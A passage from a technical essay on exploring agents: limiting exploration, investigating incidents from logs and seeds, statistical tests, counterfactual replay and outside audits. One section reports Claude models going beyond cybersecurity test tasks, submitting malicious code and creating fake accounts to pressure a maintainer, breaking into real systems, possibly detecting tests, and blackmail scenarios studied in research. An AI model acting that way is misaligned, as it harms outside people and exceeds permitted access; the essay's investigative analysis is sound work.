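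An operator choosing a floor has to weigh this drawback against the quality of the data. *Power Constrained Bandits* (Yao, Brunskill and colleagues, 2020) shows that when an agent chooses between treating and not treating, the information from each decision is proportional to p·(1−p), where p is the probability of treating. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% but only 0.09 when p is 10%. The last column of the table gives the sample size needed if the probability stays at the floor throughout.

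| Floor | Expected regret, gap 0.1, a million decisions | Largest weight for the worse option | Sample size, compared with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 276 | no limit | no limit |
| 1% | at least 1,000 | 100 | 25 times |
| 10% | at least 10,000 | 10 | 2.8 times |
| 20% | at least 20,000 | 5 | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 50,000 | 2 | the same |

Yao and colleagues calculate the lowest floor that gives a trial the power it needs. They prove that if every probability stays within the resulting limits, a large trial will have at least that power, however the agent sets its probabilities within them. They tested this on a simulator based on HeartSteps, with 20 users over 90 days and a target power of 80%. All three of their bandit algorithms reached the target with clipping, while the two that they could also test without clipping missed it. For one of the three, clipping reduced each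 user's step count by about 100 a day.

The calculation depends on guesses about the effect size and the noise. If the designers overestimate the effect, they will set the floor too low. A wrong model of the effect can do more damage. When the researchers left an important feature out of their model, the power of one clipped algorithm fell to about 40%.

Li and colleagues derive a floor for treatments that lose their effect with repetition and recover with rest. This floor is inversely proportional to the number of decisions per participant. A statistical test needs a certain number of trials, so the percentage required falls as the number of decisions grows. If 5,000 trials of the worse option are enough, a floor of 0.5% provides them over a million decisions, and the minimum regret is 500 instead of 10,000. The drawback is that weights can then reach 200.

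### Choices the agent doesn't learn from

Clipping also changes the data that the agent collects, so a regret guarantee for the original algorithm may no longer hold. Yao and colleagues solve this by hiding the forced choices from the agent. If the clipped probabilities lead to a different action from the one the agent would have taken, the software carries out the clipped action and records the result for the scientists, but leaves it out of the agent's data. If R(T) is the original bound on regret, the new bound is

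R(p_max·T) + (1 − p_max)·T.

With a ceiling of 0.9 and a million decisions, the last term is 100,000. This is ten times the loss calculated above, because the bound allows for a loss of 1 on every forced choice, while the gap in the example is only 0.1. An auditor who wants to repeat the agent's learning needs to know which records it used, so the log should mark them.

Yao and colleagues also tried a simpler method. The agent picks an action as usual, and the software sometimes switches it to the other one without recording the switch in the agent's data. With limits of 10% and 90%, B's probability would rise from 1/6 (about 17%) to 23%, although it was already above the 10% minimum. In their simulations, this method could explore more than necessary and lead to high regret.

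### Switching to a deterministic rule

With UCB, the reward record determines the next action, so an auditor can replay the choices without a seed, and the operator cannot keep redrawing until it gets an action it likes. When rewards arrive immediately, this predictability need not increase regret, since the limit formulas give UCB1 the same regret of 276 in the example.

Delayed rewards are a problem for UCB because its scores don't change between updates, so every user gets the same option until the next update. Suppose a site has ten new headlines, nine of which have click rates 10 percentage points below the best, and serves 300,000 readers between updates, as MSN might in five minutes. UCB1 shows each headline to an entire batch of readers before repeating any, which loses 270,000 clicks. Thompson sampling, starting from uniform priors, divides the first batch about evenly among the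 ten headlines. It loses 27,000 clicks in that batch and has then almost certainly found the best headline.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (Chapelle and Li, 2011) measured the effect of delayed feedback. It simulated a million rounds on a news site with ten articles, which were occasionally replaced by new ones. With immediate feedback, UCB had a regret of about 24,100 and Thompson sampling about 9,100. When feedback arrived only every 1,000 rounds, the figures were about 226,200 and 59,300. The delay thus multiplied UCB's regret by 9.4 and Thompson sampling's by 6.5. UCB already had the higher regret with immediate feedback, so much of its disadvantage was not due to delay.

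Later theory weakened the case against deterministic rules. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) proved that delay adds a limited amount to UCB1's regret bound. Each worse option adds its gap from the best option times the largest number of its rewards outstanding at once. In the ten-headline example, this comes to the same 270,000 clicks. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) analysed a rule that divides each batch evenly among the remaining options and then drops those clearly behind. The rule needs very few batches to come close to the best possible worst-case regret. An operator who wants predictable choices but gets feedback slowly should therefore use a rule designed for batches.

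Predictability also helps an adversary. An opponent who controls the rewards and can compute the agent's next choice can give that option a reward of 0 and the other option a reward of 1. Over a million rounds the agent earns nothing, while one of the two options would have earned at least 500,000 if chosen every time. Any deterministic rule can fail in this way. Randomness alone isn't a complete defence, because Thompson sampling is random but still relies on rewards not responding to its choices. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) presents Exp3, a random rule designed for hostile conditions. For two options and a million rounds, its expected regret against any reward sequence fixed in advance is at most about 3,100.

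Few websites face an opponent that powerful. But a rival who sends fake visits to make the headline agent abandon B could time them with just an up-to-date copy of the reward record, and would no longer need the seed.

The log also loses most of its value for off-policy evaluation, because UCB gives one option a probability of 1 and the others 0. Yao and colleagues couldn't apply their test to unclipped UCB because the test divides by p·(1−p), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1. Clipping avoids this problem. With two options and a 10% floor, the agent follows UCB 90% of the time and picks the other option 10% of the time. The logged probability is then always 0.9 or 0.1, without the calculations that Thompson sampling requires. In the HeartSteps simulations, clipped UCB had about the same power and average reward as a clipped form of Thompson sampling. The floor can still reduce reward, because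 the agent must sometimes choose the option that UCB ranks lower.

### Staying close to a baseline

A floor makes an agent explore more, but an operator with a satisfactory existing policy may be more worried about exploring too much. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) address this problem in *Conservative Bandits*. If the existing option, or baseline, has an average reward of μ_0, their agent must satisfy

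μ(a_1) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α)·μ_0·t

in every round t, with high probability. Here μ(a_s) is the average reward of the option chosen in round s, and α is the fraction of the baseline's reward that the operator is willing to risk.

In each round, the agent finds the option that UCB would choose. It then calculates a cautious estimate of the total reward if it tries that option, using the lower end of each uncertain option's confidence interval. If the estimate meets the requirement, the agent tries the option. Otherwise, it uses the baseline.

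Suppose headline A is the baseline, with a known click rate of 60%, and headline B is new. α is 10%, so the site must average at least 0.54 clicks per reader. Before it has any data on B, the agent has to assume that nobody will click on it. After nine readers have seen A, the expected total is 5.4 clicks, which is what the site needs after ten readers, so the tenth reader can see B. The agent can show B to one reader in ten as long as B's lower bound stays at zero, and more often as the bound rises.

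This caution adds regret only if a new option is better than the baseline, because the agent is then slower to adopt it. Wu and colleagues bound the extra regret by a term of order K·ln T/(α·μ_0), where K is the number of new options. For one new headline and a million readers, this term is about 230 clicks, ignoring constants, and halving α doubles it. Wu and colleagues also prove that any algorithm must incur extra regret of order K/(α·μ_0) in the worst case.

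The constraint applies to the running total, not to individual users. After showing A to 10,000 readers, the agent can show B to the next 1,111 even if none of them clicks. An operator who wants to protect each user needs a limit that applies in every round, like the one for constrained bandits in the previous section. The conservative rule is also deterministic, so its log has the same weakness as UCB's. Adding a floor would help, but the floor can conflict with the constraint. If B might get no clicks at all, a 10% floor uses up the whole 10% allowance on average, and an unlucky series of draws would exceed it.

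### Exploring only among approved actions

The operator can also decide in advance which actions the agent may try. Microsoft's support bot uses business rules for this. Trella and colleagues note that in clinical trials of drugs and other treatments that may have side effects, the permitted actions depend on the participant's current state.

Such a restriction can reduce regret or increase it. In the million-decision example, removing an option that is 0.1 worse than the best reduces regret by about 276. If the operator mistakenly removes the best option, when it is 0.1 better than the next best, the site loses 100,000, and the agent can't discover the error because it never tries that option.

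The bot's developers had to decide which of their old rules to protect in this way. Karampatziakis and colleagues found that most of the rules weren't important to the business. One rule, for example, favoured step-by-step dialogues over support articles, although some uncommon problems had only an article. With little data, the original developers had assumed that dialogues were better. The team kept only the important rules as firm limits and used assumptions like this one as a starting policy that the agent could test.

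The bot logs the permitted actions and the longer list that the rules filtered. An analyst can use these records to estimate the effect of a stricter rule, because the bot has already tried every action that would remain. For a looser rule, she can count how often it would have added an option, but she has no data on how users would have responded to those options.

A ranking system can restrict exploration to the least prominent position. In *Evaluation of Explore-Exploit Policies in Multi-result Ranking Systems*, Yankov, Berkhin and Li describe a map search box that suggests up to five places as the user types. The agent can replace only the fifth suggestion, and only with a candidate that ranked just below it. The first four suggestions remain predictable, and a bad replacement does little harm.

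Yankov and colleagues estimated how exploring would affect clicks before they exposed any users to it. They took old logs of five suggestions and simulated a system that showed only two and explored in the second position. The logs already recorded whether users had clicked on the third, fourth or fifth suggestion, so those suggestions could serve as the alternatives. Because users click less on lower positions, the simulation tends to underestimate how well these alternatives would do in second place. Even so, some versions of Thompson sampling got more clicks than the existing ranking while they explored, because they corrected errors in its scores, so an agent can incur regret and still do better than the system it replaces.

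## Investigating an incident

Limits on exploration make bad choices rarer, but an agent that still randomizes will make some. Suppose a health app wakes a user at 3 a.m. with a reminder to exercise, and he complains. The cause may be an unlucky draw from sensible probabilities, a policy that gave the reminder too high a probability, an update that damaged the policy, or a failure in the software around the agent.

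### The order of investigation

The investigator first recovers the context the agent used and the version of its policy. As on MSN, she can't infer the version from the date. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the server in the MiWaves trial once ran out of memory during the daily update, and the agent kept using its old parameters until the next day. Anyone who assumed the update had worked would have replayed that day's decisions with the wrong policy.

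She then replays the draw and checks that it selects the logged action and that the user received that action. Next she reads off the action's probability and recalculates it from the context and the policy. If everything agrees, she traces where the probability came from by repeating the update that produced the policy, and perhaps earlier updates too.

| What she finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|
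| The user received something other than the logged action | A fault after the decision, such as an override or a failed delivery |
| The logged context doesn't match the user's real situation | A fault in a sensor or in the data supply |
| The recalculated probability differs from the logged one | The wrong policy version, altered inputs or faulty logging |
| The probabilities agree, but the seed gives another action | A fault in the generator, or a reordered list of actions |
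| Repeating the update gives different parameters | Lost or reordered data, or an unrecorded change of settings |
| Everything agrees, and the probability was high | A bad policy, or a bug in the learning software |
| Everything agrees, and the probability was low | An unlucky draw |

A policy can perform badly even if nothing has malfunctioned. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data and then stopped updating it. Because the news changed, the policy achieved only 73% of the click rate of a policy trained on that day's data on the second day, and 46% on the third.

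### The faulty MSN model

A bug in the learning software is harder to find, because repeating the update reproduces the bug. The faulty MSN model described earlier, which had the wrong range of predictions, was an example. If the range had been 0 to 1, for instance, while the actual rewards were −1 and 0, the model would have predicted the same reward, 0, for every article, but each decision would still have matched its log.

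Agarwal and colleagues report that they traced the cause correctly only after they could replay the whole system. In a live system, events can arrive late, change order or disappear, and the policy keeps changing in response, so engineers can't easily tell whether a bad model is due to the data or the learning software. Replaying the recorded events offline lets them tell which is at fault.

Continuously comparing a deployed policy with a simple baseline can reveal a problem before anyone knows its cause. The Decision Service can use its logged probabilities to estimate how the baseline would have done with the same visitors. In one demonstration, each estimate was ready within about ten seconds of the interaction. Agarwal and colleagues suggest rolling back a policy automatically if it falls too far behind the baseline, although none of their deployments yet had alerts for this in production.

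### Faults around the agent

Many of the faults in the trial of the toothbrushing app Oralytics had nothing to do with learning. Trella and colleagues list seven engineering problems that triggered a fallback procedure the team had specified in advance.

| Fault | Occasions | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's software crashed | 2 | 23 and 24 | The phone used the last schedule it had received |
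| The agent could not read its own database | 3 | 1, 1 and 5 | The agent chose each prompt with probability 0.5 |
| Data on app use did not arrive | 2 | 1 each time | The agent left the affected data out of its updates |

The missing data had two causes. As more participants joined, the agent sent more requests than the system allowed, and the system stopped responding to them. Another time, one participant's data arrived in a form the software couldn't read. The team restarted the database each time it failed, but still didn't know why it had failed when they published their account. The list of faults also needs checking, because it dates several of them to late 2024, months after the trial ended.

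The fallbacks affect which probability an investigator should use. Every morning, the agent drew up a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days, and a participant's phone collected the latest schedule when she opened the app. Trella and colleagues explain that the agent used current information for the first day of the schedule. For the next two weeks, it used her latest brushing average and assumed she hadn't opened the app. After that, every prompt had a probability of 0.5. If a participant hadn't opened the app for three weeks, the policy in force that day did not affect her prompts.

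Choosing at random during a fault is better for later analysis than always withholding the prompt. The logged probability of 0.5 is valid, so an analyst can still use these decisions to compare sending a prompt with not sending one.

In two incidents, replaying the agent would not have revealed the fault. In Oralytics, clinic staff noticed on the dashboard that only a few participants had prompts scheduled. The agent had produced its schedules correctly, but the main controller, which passed them to the phones, had stopped waiting too soon and sent some participants blank ones. On the first day of MiWaves, the team removed some fraudulent participants without updating the agent's list of participants, so some people received treatments the agent had chosen for others. To find either fault, an investigator would have had to compare the agent's log with what reached the phones.

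The team sorted problems by severity. Red ones endanger participants or the scientific value of the data, yellow ones stop the agent from learning or personalising, and green ones only need documenting. An engineering fault caused the data of 7 of the 79 Oralytics participants to be saved incorrectly. The data could not be recovered, so the researchers had to leave those participants out of their analysis.

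### After an unlucky draw

Suppose the 3 a.m. reminder passes every check and had a probability of 0.002. If the agent makes 50,000 such decisions, it will send about 100 of these reminders. The operator could have worked that out before launch, so they can't blame the incident on chance, even though this user was unlucky.

People put the reminder on the list of options and chose the exploration rule that gave it a probability of 0.002. On MSN, editors select the articles, and the agent explored in 33% of its decisions by choosing among them uniformly. With 30 articles on the list, each one gets at least 1.1% of the views, however badly it does. At a thousand requests per second, that is 11 views a second. The number of people who see a harmful article is therefore a consequence of the design, even though chance determines which people see it.

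The investigator should ask whether the option needed to be available, whether a lower probability would have been enough to learn from, and whether anyone had weighed the expected harm. A bad outcome doesn't by itself show that the designers chose wrongly. A trial of prompts has to send some useless ones to find out which they are, and it would be unfair to judge its designers by what only the trial revealed. But they could have ruled out prompts at 3 a.m. beforehand, because they already knew that people are asleep then.

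### Testing a run of events against chance

A single event with a probability of 0.002 tells the investigator little about whether that probability was right. To test it, she can use the same comparison that exposes failing seeds, between an action's count and the sum of its logged probabilities. If p_t is the probability of the harmful action in decision t, the expected count and its variance are

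E = p_1 + … + p_N and V = p_1(1 − p_1) + … + p_N(1 − p_N).

The test statistic is z = (observed count − E)/√V. The probabilities can differ between decisions and change as the agent learns, provided each was correct when the agent made its draw.

For 50,000 decisions with a probability of 0.002 each, the expected count E is 100 and the standard deviation is 10. A count of 115 would be unremarkable, but 160 is six standard deviations above E, and the chance of a count at least that high is about one in 50 million. Either a fault is producing extra reminders or the logged probabilities are wrong.

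She can use the logged draws to help tell which. Suppose the agent sends the reminder when u is 0.998 or higher. If about 100 draws fall in that range but 160 users received the reminder, something after the draw caused the other 60. If 160 draws fall in the range, the generator or its seeds are faulty. If the draws are spread evenly but the recalculated probabilities average 0.0032, the log is wrong. She can also split the count by server. If the site has 20 equally busy servers, each should send about 5 of the reminders, so one that has sent 65 is easy to spot.

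Before concluding there is a fault, she should rule out shared seeds. If groups of ten users shared a draw, the standard deviation would be 32 instead of 10, and 160 would be less than two standard deviations above the expected count.

The investigator also has to account for what led her to check. A dashboard that tracks a thousand kinds of event and raises an alarm at three standard deviations will raise at least one false alarm on average, even if every probability is correct. If a cluster of complaints led her to count the events, she should test her suspicion on events from another period.

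Small errors can easily go undetected. If the true probability were 10% higher than the logged one, the expected count would be 110, only one standard deviation above 100. Detecting a 10% excess at three standard deviations takes about 450,000 decisions. Oralytics and MiWaves both had simpler alarms for too many or too few prompts. These alarms never found a problem, but they would have missed any fault that kept the totals within the permitted range.

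### Anthropic's sampling bug

The same test applies to language models, because they also draw from known probabilities. Before each draw, the software keeps only the most likely tokens, called the top k. On August 25, 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, deployed new code for this step. According to *a postmortem of three recent issues*, a condensed copy of the company's account, the code triggered a hidden bug in the compiler for its TPU chips.

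The software used a fast approximation to find the k most likely tokens, and the bug sometimes made it leave out the most likely one. An earlier workaround had hidden the problem until the new code removed that workaround. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. On September 12, Anthropic added an older model, Opus 3, to the affected models listed in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code from that model too as a precaution.

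Two other faults made the bug harder to recognise. One sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. The other sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. InfoQ (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports didn't suggest a single cause.

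Anthropic's routine evaluations missed the decline. Privacy controls also hindered the investigation by keeping engineers from seeing the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs, according to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic*. In its incident log, Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs.

Counting tokens could have exposed the sampling bug without anyone reading a conversation. Suppose the most likely token has an average probability of 0.8 after the software removes unlikely tokens as intended. In 100,000 tokens, the model should choose it about 80,000 times, with a standard deviation of at most about 126. If a bug removed that token in 1% of draws, the count would be about 800 too low, which is more than six standard deviations. The operator would need to take the probabilities from an exact calculation, because those from the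 faulty step would match its output.

A rerun won't reproduce a fault if it leaves out the condition that triggers it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its programming tool worse in March and April 2026. One was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting it at every turn, so the model lost its record of why it had made earlier choices. A rerun that began with a new session could not have shown this bug. Neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' own use of the tool reproduced the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments also made this bug harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

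Another of the three changes was an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic found the instruction's effect by removing lines from the model's instructions one at a time and repeating a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a drop of 3%.

### Changing the policy but keeping the noise

An investigator who knows the cause of an incident may still want to know whether a different policy would have prevented it. She can check by recomputing the decision with the new policy and the same random draw. The seventh reader, for example, had a u of 0.91 and saw headline B, which had a probability of 1/6. If the policy had given B a probability of 1/10, the reader would still have seen B, because it would have covered every u from 0.9 upwards. If B's probability had been 1/20, the reader would have seen A.

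With three or more options, the answer can depend on the order in which the software lists them, which is arbitrary. Suppose options A, B and C have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and a new policy changes these to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. A user with a u of 0.25 received B under the old policy, because A covered the range up to 0.2 and B the range from 0.2 to 0.4. Under the new policy, A covers the range up to 0.3, so he gets A. He switches from B to A even though B's probability has doubled and A's has risen by only half. If the list had begun with B, he would have received A under the old policy and B under the new one.

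Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, propose a model that avoids such switches. It adds separate Gumbel noise g_i to each option, as in the language-model sampling described earlier, and chooses the option with the highest value of

ln p_i + g_i.

If the policy changes and the g_i stay the same, the choice can move from i to j only if j's probability has been multiplied by a larger factor than i's. In the example, B's probability has risen by the largest factor, so everyone who received B would receive it again. With a single u and the order A, B, C, only half of them would.

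If the agent drew its actions with the Gumbel-max method, the investigator can recover the noise values g_i from the seed and work out what the software would have done. If it drew them some other way, the Gumbel-max answer describes a different agent with the same probabilities. If nobody recorded the noise, the investigator can generate many sets of g_i, keep those that reproduce the actual choice and apply the new policy to each, which gives a probability instead of a definite answer.

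The user's response is harder to work out, because no seed determines it. Suppose a reader saw B and didn't click, and the true click rates are 60% for A and 50% for B. Under the Gumbel-max model, the probability that she would have clicked on A is 20%. If her responses to the two headlines were independent, it would be 60%. The click rates are consistent with any probability from 20% to 100%, depending on how the two responses are related. Even a perfect trial can't show which probability is right, because nobody can observe how the same reader would have responded to the other headline at that moment.

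Oberst and Sontag applied their model to simulated patients with sepsis, where the noise lies in how each patient responds to treatment. They used it to find the patients for whom, according to the model, a new treatment policy would have made the most difference. Doctors can then review those patients' records and judge whether the predicted improvement is believable. This is a good use of an untestable assumption, because the model is used only to suggest which cases to review.

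Two later papers extend the idea to language models. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), Chatzi and colleagues keep the noise used to generate a text, change part of the text and let the model rewrite the rest with the same noise. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (2024), Ravfogel and colleagues infer noise that could have produced an existing text, then use it to generate what an altered model would have written. They found that common methods of editing a model had unintended side effects on its text. Comparing the two texts becomes less meaningful once they diverge. If the new version has one extra word, for example, the noise for the hundredth token applies to a different point in the sentence.

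### Redrawing to see how typical the event was

The second kind of "what if" keeps the policy fixed and redraws the noise many times. It shows how often the set-up produces such an event, but not what would have happened to a particular user. The answer depends on where the rerun starts. To measure the agent as it was that day, the investigator redraws only the seventh reader's headline, and that reader gets B 17% of the time. To measure the design, the investigator also redraws the first two readers' clicks, at true rates of 60% and 50%. The agent's beliefs then change too, and the figure rises to 47%.

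The simulated trials that confirmed some of what the Oralytics agent had learned were redraws of this kind, and they also cast doubt on one pattern. In one of the 16 situations examined, the agent seemed to have learned that prompts worked on mornings when a participant had been brushing poorly, had received prompts 45% of the time and had not opened the app the day before. But its estimates looked much the same in the simulations, where prompts had no effect in that situation, so the pattern was probably due to chance. This conclusion relies on a simulator fitted to 72 participants. The agent's draws in it follow known rules, but its model of brushing may be wrong.

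Rerunning a language-model agent is often the only practical way to learn whether an action was a fluke. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests. In the most severe case, according to AISI (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

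How typical an incident looks depends on how broadly the investigator defines it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of the 43 evaluation runs. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%, so going beyond the task was not a rare event. The fake accounts may have been less common. If they appeared in only one run, their true rate could be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 12%.

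A rerun also has to look the same to the model. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard, and a closed copy of the test would have no real maintainer to respond. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. It may be better training, or the models may have realised they were being tested. If they did realise, a hundred harmless reruns would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

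Investigators can also restart a run partway through. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues studied test scenarios in which models resort to blackmail. They replaced individual sentences in a model's written reasoning with newly sampled ones and let the model continue. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model blackmailed someone. An investigator who read only a single transcript could easily have taken such a sentence as the motive.

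An investigator who searches an incomplete set of records can miss an incident. This happened with one of four other incidents in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

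In all four, the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. To find out whether the false statement mattered, an investigator could run the agent many times with it and many times with a true one. Suppose the agent attacked a real system in 20% of the runs with the false statement and 2% of the runs with the true one. Then, whatever she assumes about the noise, at least 90% of the attacks made with the false statement would not have happened with the true one. In this case, redrawing nearly answers the question about the individual run as well.

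## Testing by repeated trials

An outside auditor usually has no logs, seeds or transcripts, so she can only use the system as a customer would and record what it does. She learns very little from a single harmless visit to the headline site, because even a site that harmed 90% of its visitors would give her a harmless visit 10% of the time.

### The rule of three

Suppose each trial causes harm with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)^n. After n harmless trials, the auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The limit is where

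(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If an agent causes no harm in n independent trials, an auditor can be 95% confident that its harm rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Three hundred harmless trials give a limit of about 1%, and 3,000 give about 0.1%. If one trial does cause harm, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the auditor needs about 470 trials to bring it down to 1%.

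The trials have to resemble the use the auditor is worried about. For example, three hundred probes of a health app at noon don't show how it handles reminders at 3 a.m.

The bound also applies only to the agent's current mixture of options. If headline B has a probability of 1/6, about 50 of her 300 visits will show B, so they can only bound B's harm rate at about 6%. If the agent later learns to show B to everyone, the site's harm rate could rise from under 1% to nearly 6%.

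### Options the agent stops trying

Even the operator's complete log may contain too few uses of an option to put a tight bound on its harm rate. For example, by the choice-count formula, Gaussian Thompson sampling with a gap of 0.5 and noise of 1 uses the worse option only about 110 times in a million decisions. If none of those uses causes harm, the rule of three bounds the option's harm rate at 2.7%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 harmless uses, and the agent would use the option that often only after some 2 × 10^16 decisions, or about 600,000 years at a thousand decisions per second.

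Not knowing the exact harm rate has limited consequences as long as the agent keeps avoiding the option, because even a rate of 2.7% would mean about three people harmed in 110 uses. The uncertainty matters more if the harm is severe, or if conditions change and the agent starts choosing the option for nearly everyone.

The operator could guarantee the evidence by setting a small minimum probability of use. Over a million decisions, a minimum of 0.03% gives at least 300 uses on average and raises the regret from about 55 to at least 150. But if the true harm rate is 1%, those 300 uses will harm about three people.

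### Forcing the option in a sandbox

A tester can force the agent to take the option 300 times in a sandbox, a test environment cut off from real users. This works well when the harm depends only on the software, such as a reminder going out during hours the user has blocked.

Testing by repeated trials works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency* (Thorburn, Stray and Bengani, 2024) discusses mock social media apps that researchers build and pay people to use. It points out that people may behave differently on these apps than on a real platform, partly because a small app lacks a large platform's network of users.

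Forcing the option also changes who receives it. A live agent picks an option for the users it seems to suit, whereas a tester may try it on a random sample. For example, an agent might send late reminders mainly to people who are often awake at night, some of whom may have insomnia. Forcing 300 reminders on randomly chosen users could miss the harm to those with insomnia. The tester should therefore sample contexts in which the agent is likely to choose the option.

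Thorburn and colleagues argue for running experiments on the platforms themselves. Large platforms run hundreds of experiments every week, but outsiders cannot start their own and rarely see the results. The EU's Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits, and guidance on the act includes experiments among the tests auditors may perform. In 2024 it was still unclear whether this would extend to randomized trials.

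### Identical twins and the noise floor

To test whether a system treats two groups differently, an auditor can create pairs of accounts that differ only in, for example, stated gender, and compare what they see. She also needs pairs of identical accounts, to measure how often chance alone produces a difference. If a site shows every user headline B with probability 1/6 and headline A otherwise, two identical accounts will see different headlines 28% of the time. This rate is the noise floor, and she can attribute to gender only differences beyond it.

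Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues used this method in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), an extended version of a 2013 conference paper. They recruited 200 people with Google accounts and 100 with Bing accounts, and had each person's browser run 80 searches. For each search, two scripts logged in to fresh accounts and ran the same search at the same time, through the same search-engine address. The differences between the two fresh accounts' results gave the noise floor. Personalization changed 11.7% of results on Google and 15.8% on Bing, above that floor.

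They then created accounts of their own to find the cause. Each experiment varied one feature, such as age, gender, browser or search history, and included a duplicate of one account. Only logging in and the location of the user's internet address had a measurable effect. These results describe the search engines of 2012 and 2013, but the method of duplicating an account still applies.

Duplicating one account may not be enough to audit an exploring agent, because the agent may be less certain about some users than about others. Suppose the site shows B to men with probability 1/6 and to women with probability 3/10. Two male accounts would then get different results 28% of the time, two female accounts 42%, and a male and a female account 37%. An auditor who duplicated only the male account would see an effect of 9 percentage points. If she duplicated only the female account, the mixed pairs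 would differ less often than the identical pairs, and she might conclude that gender had no effect.

She should duplicate both. If the two probabilities are p and q, mixed pairs differ more often than the average identical pair by

[p(1−q) + q(1−p)] − [p(1−p) + q(1−q)] = (p − q)².

In the example this is only 1.8 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, she would need about 11,000 mixed pairs and as many identical ones. Counting how often each group sees B instead takes only about 150 men and 150 women.

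### Exploration on TikTok

A difference between two feeds may come from exploration or from what the system has learned about each user. Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two from outside the system in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*. 347 TikTok users donated their viewing histories, and the researchers analysed the first 1,000 videos seen by each of the 220 users who had seen at least that many.

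Vombatkere and colleagues labelled a TikTok video as exploitation if it met any of seven conditions, such as sharing a hashtag with a video the user had liked among the previous 50. They labelled all other videos as exploration. Because videos can match by coincidence, they also shuffled the videos between users, and 20% were still labelled as exploitation. The share was 31% for five bots that watched, skipped, liked and followed according to fixed probabilities, and a little over 50% for real users. Allowing for coincidental matches, they conclude that TikTok exploits users' interests in 30% to 50% of the videos.

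These labels measure similarity, not randomness. A video that TikTok shows to everyone because it is popular would usually count as exploration, even if TikTok didn't choose it at random. The figures therefore don't give TikTok's action probabilities. The study also names liking and following as the main drivers of personalization, but this is partly circular, because likes and follows are among the conditions for the label. A user who likes more videos gives later videos more chances to match.

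*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier audit using pairs of bots, with one bot in each pair as the control. Unlike the earlier audit, it found that watching a video for longer had the strongest effect. However, when the researchers requested the bots' data from TikTok, the likes and follows were missing for most accounts, so TikTok's algorithm may never have received them.

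The noise was also much greater than in an audit about three years earlier. Two bots that behaved identically at the same time had feeds with a hashtag similarity of 10%, down from 35%.

A few control accounts may not measure such noise well. The average popularity of the videos fell over the run by 18% for the controls in one set of experiments and by 66% for those in another, although both had the same instructions and neither liked or followed anything. In the first set, it fell by 67% for bots that liked videos or followed creators at random, so comparing them only with their own controls could overstate the effect of those actions.

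### Two tests for language models

Customers who use a language model through a programming interface (API) face a similar problem. The provider may have replaced the model with a cheaper version, but different answers to the same prompt don't prove this, because the original model's answers also vary. An auditor can count how often each of two headlines appears, but this doesn't work for long texts because almost every one is unique.

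Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, solve this by measuring how similar the texts are. The auditor needs only text samples from the API and from a trusted copy of the model. The similarity of two texts is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. If S_PP is the average similarity between texts from the trusted copy, S_QQ between texts from the API, and S_PQ between one of each, the test statistic is

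S_PP + S_QQ − 2·S_PQ.

This is the paired-account comparison again, and for two headlines it would equal 2(p − q)². Because the test compares every text with every other, it extracts much more information from the data than separate pairs would. To see whether the result could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the texts between the two sources many times and count how often the statistic is at least as large as the original value.

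With 25 prompts and ten responses to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models with compressed weights or hidden watermarks. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to audit 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

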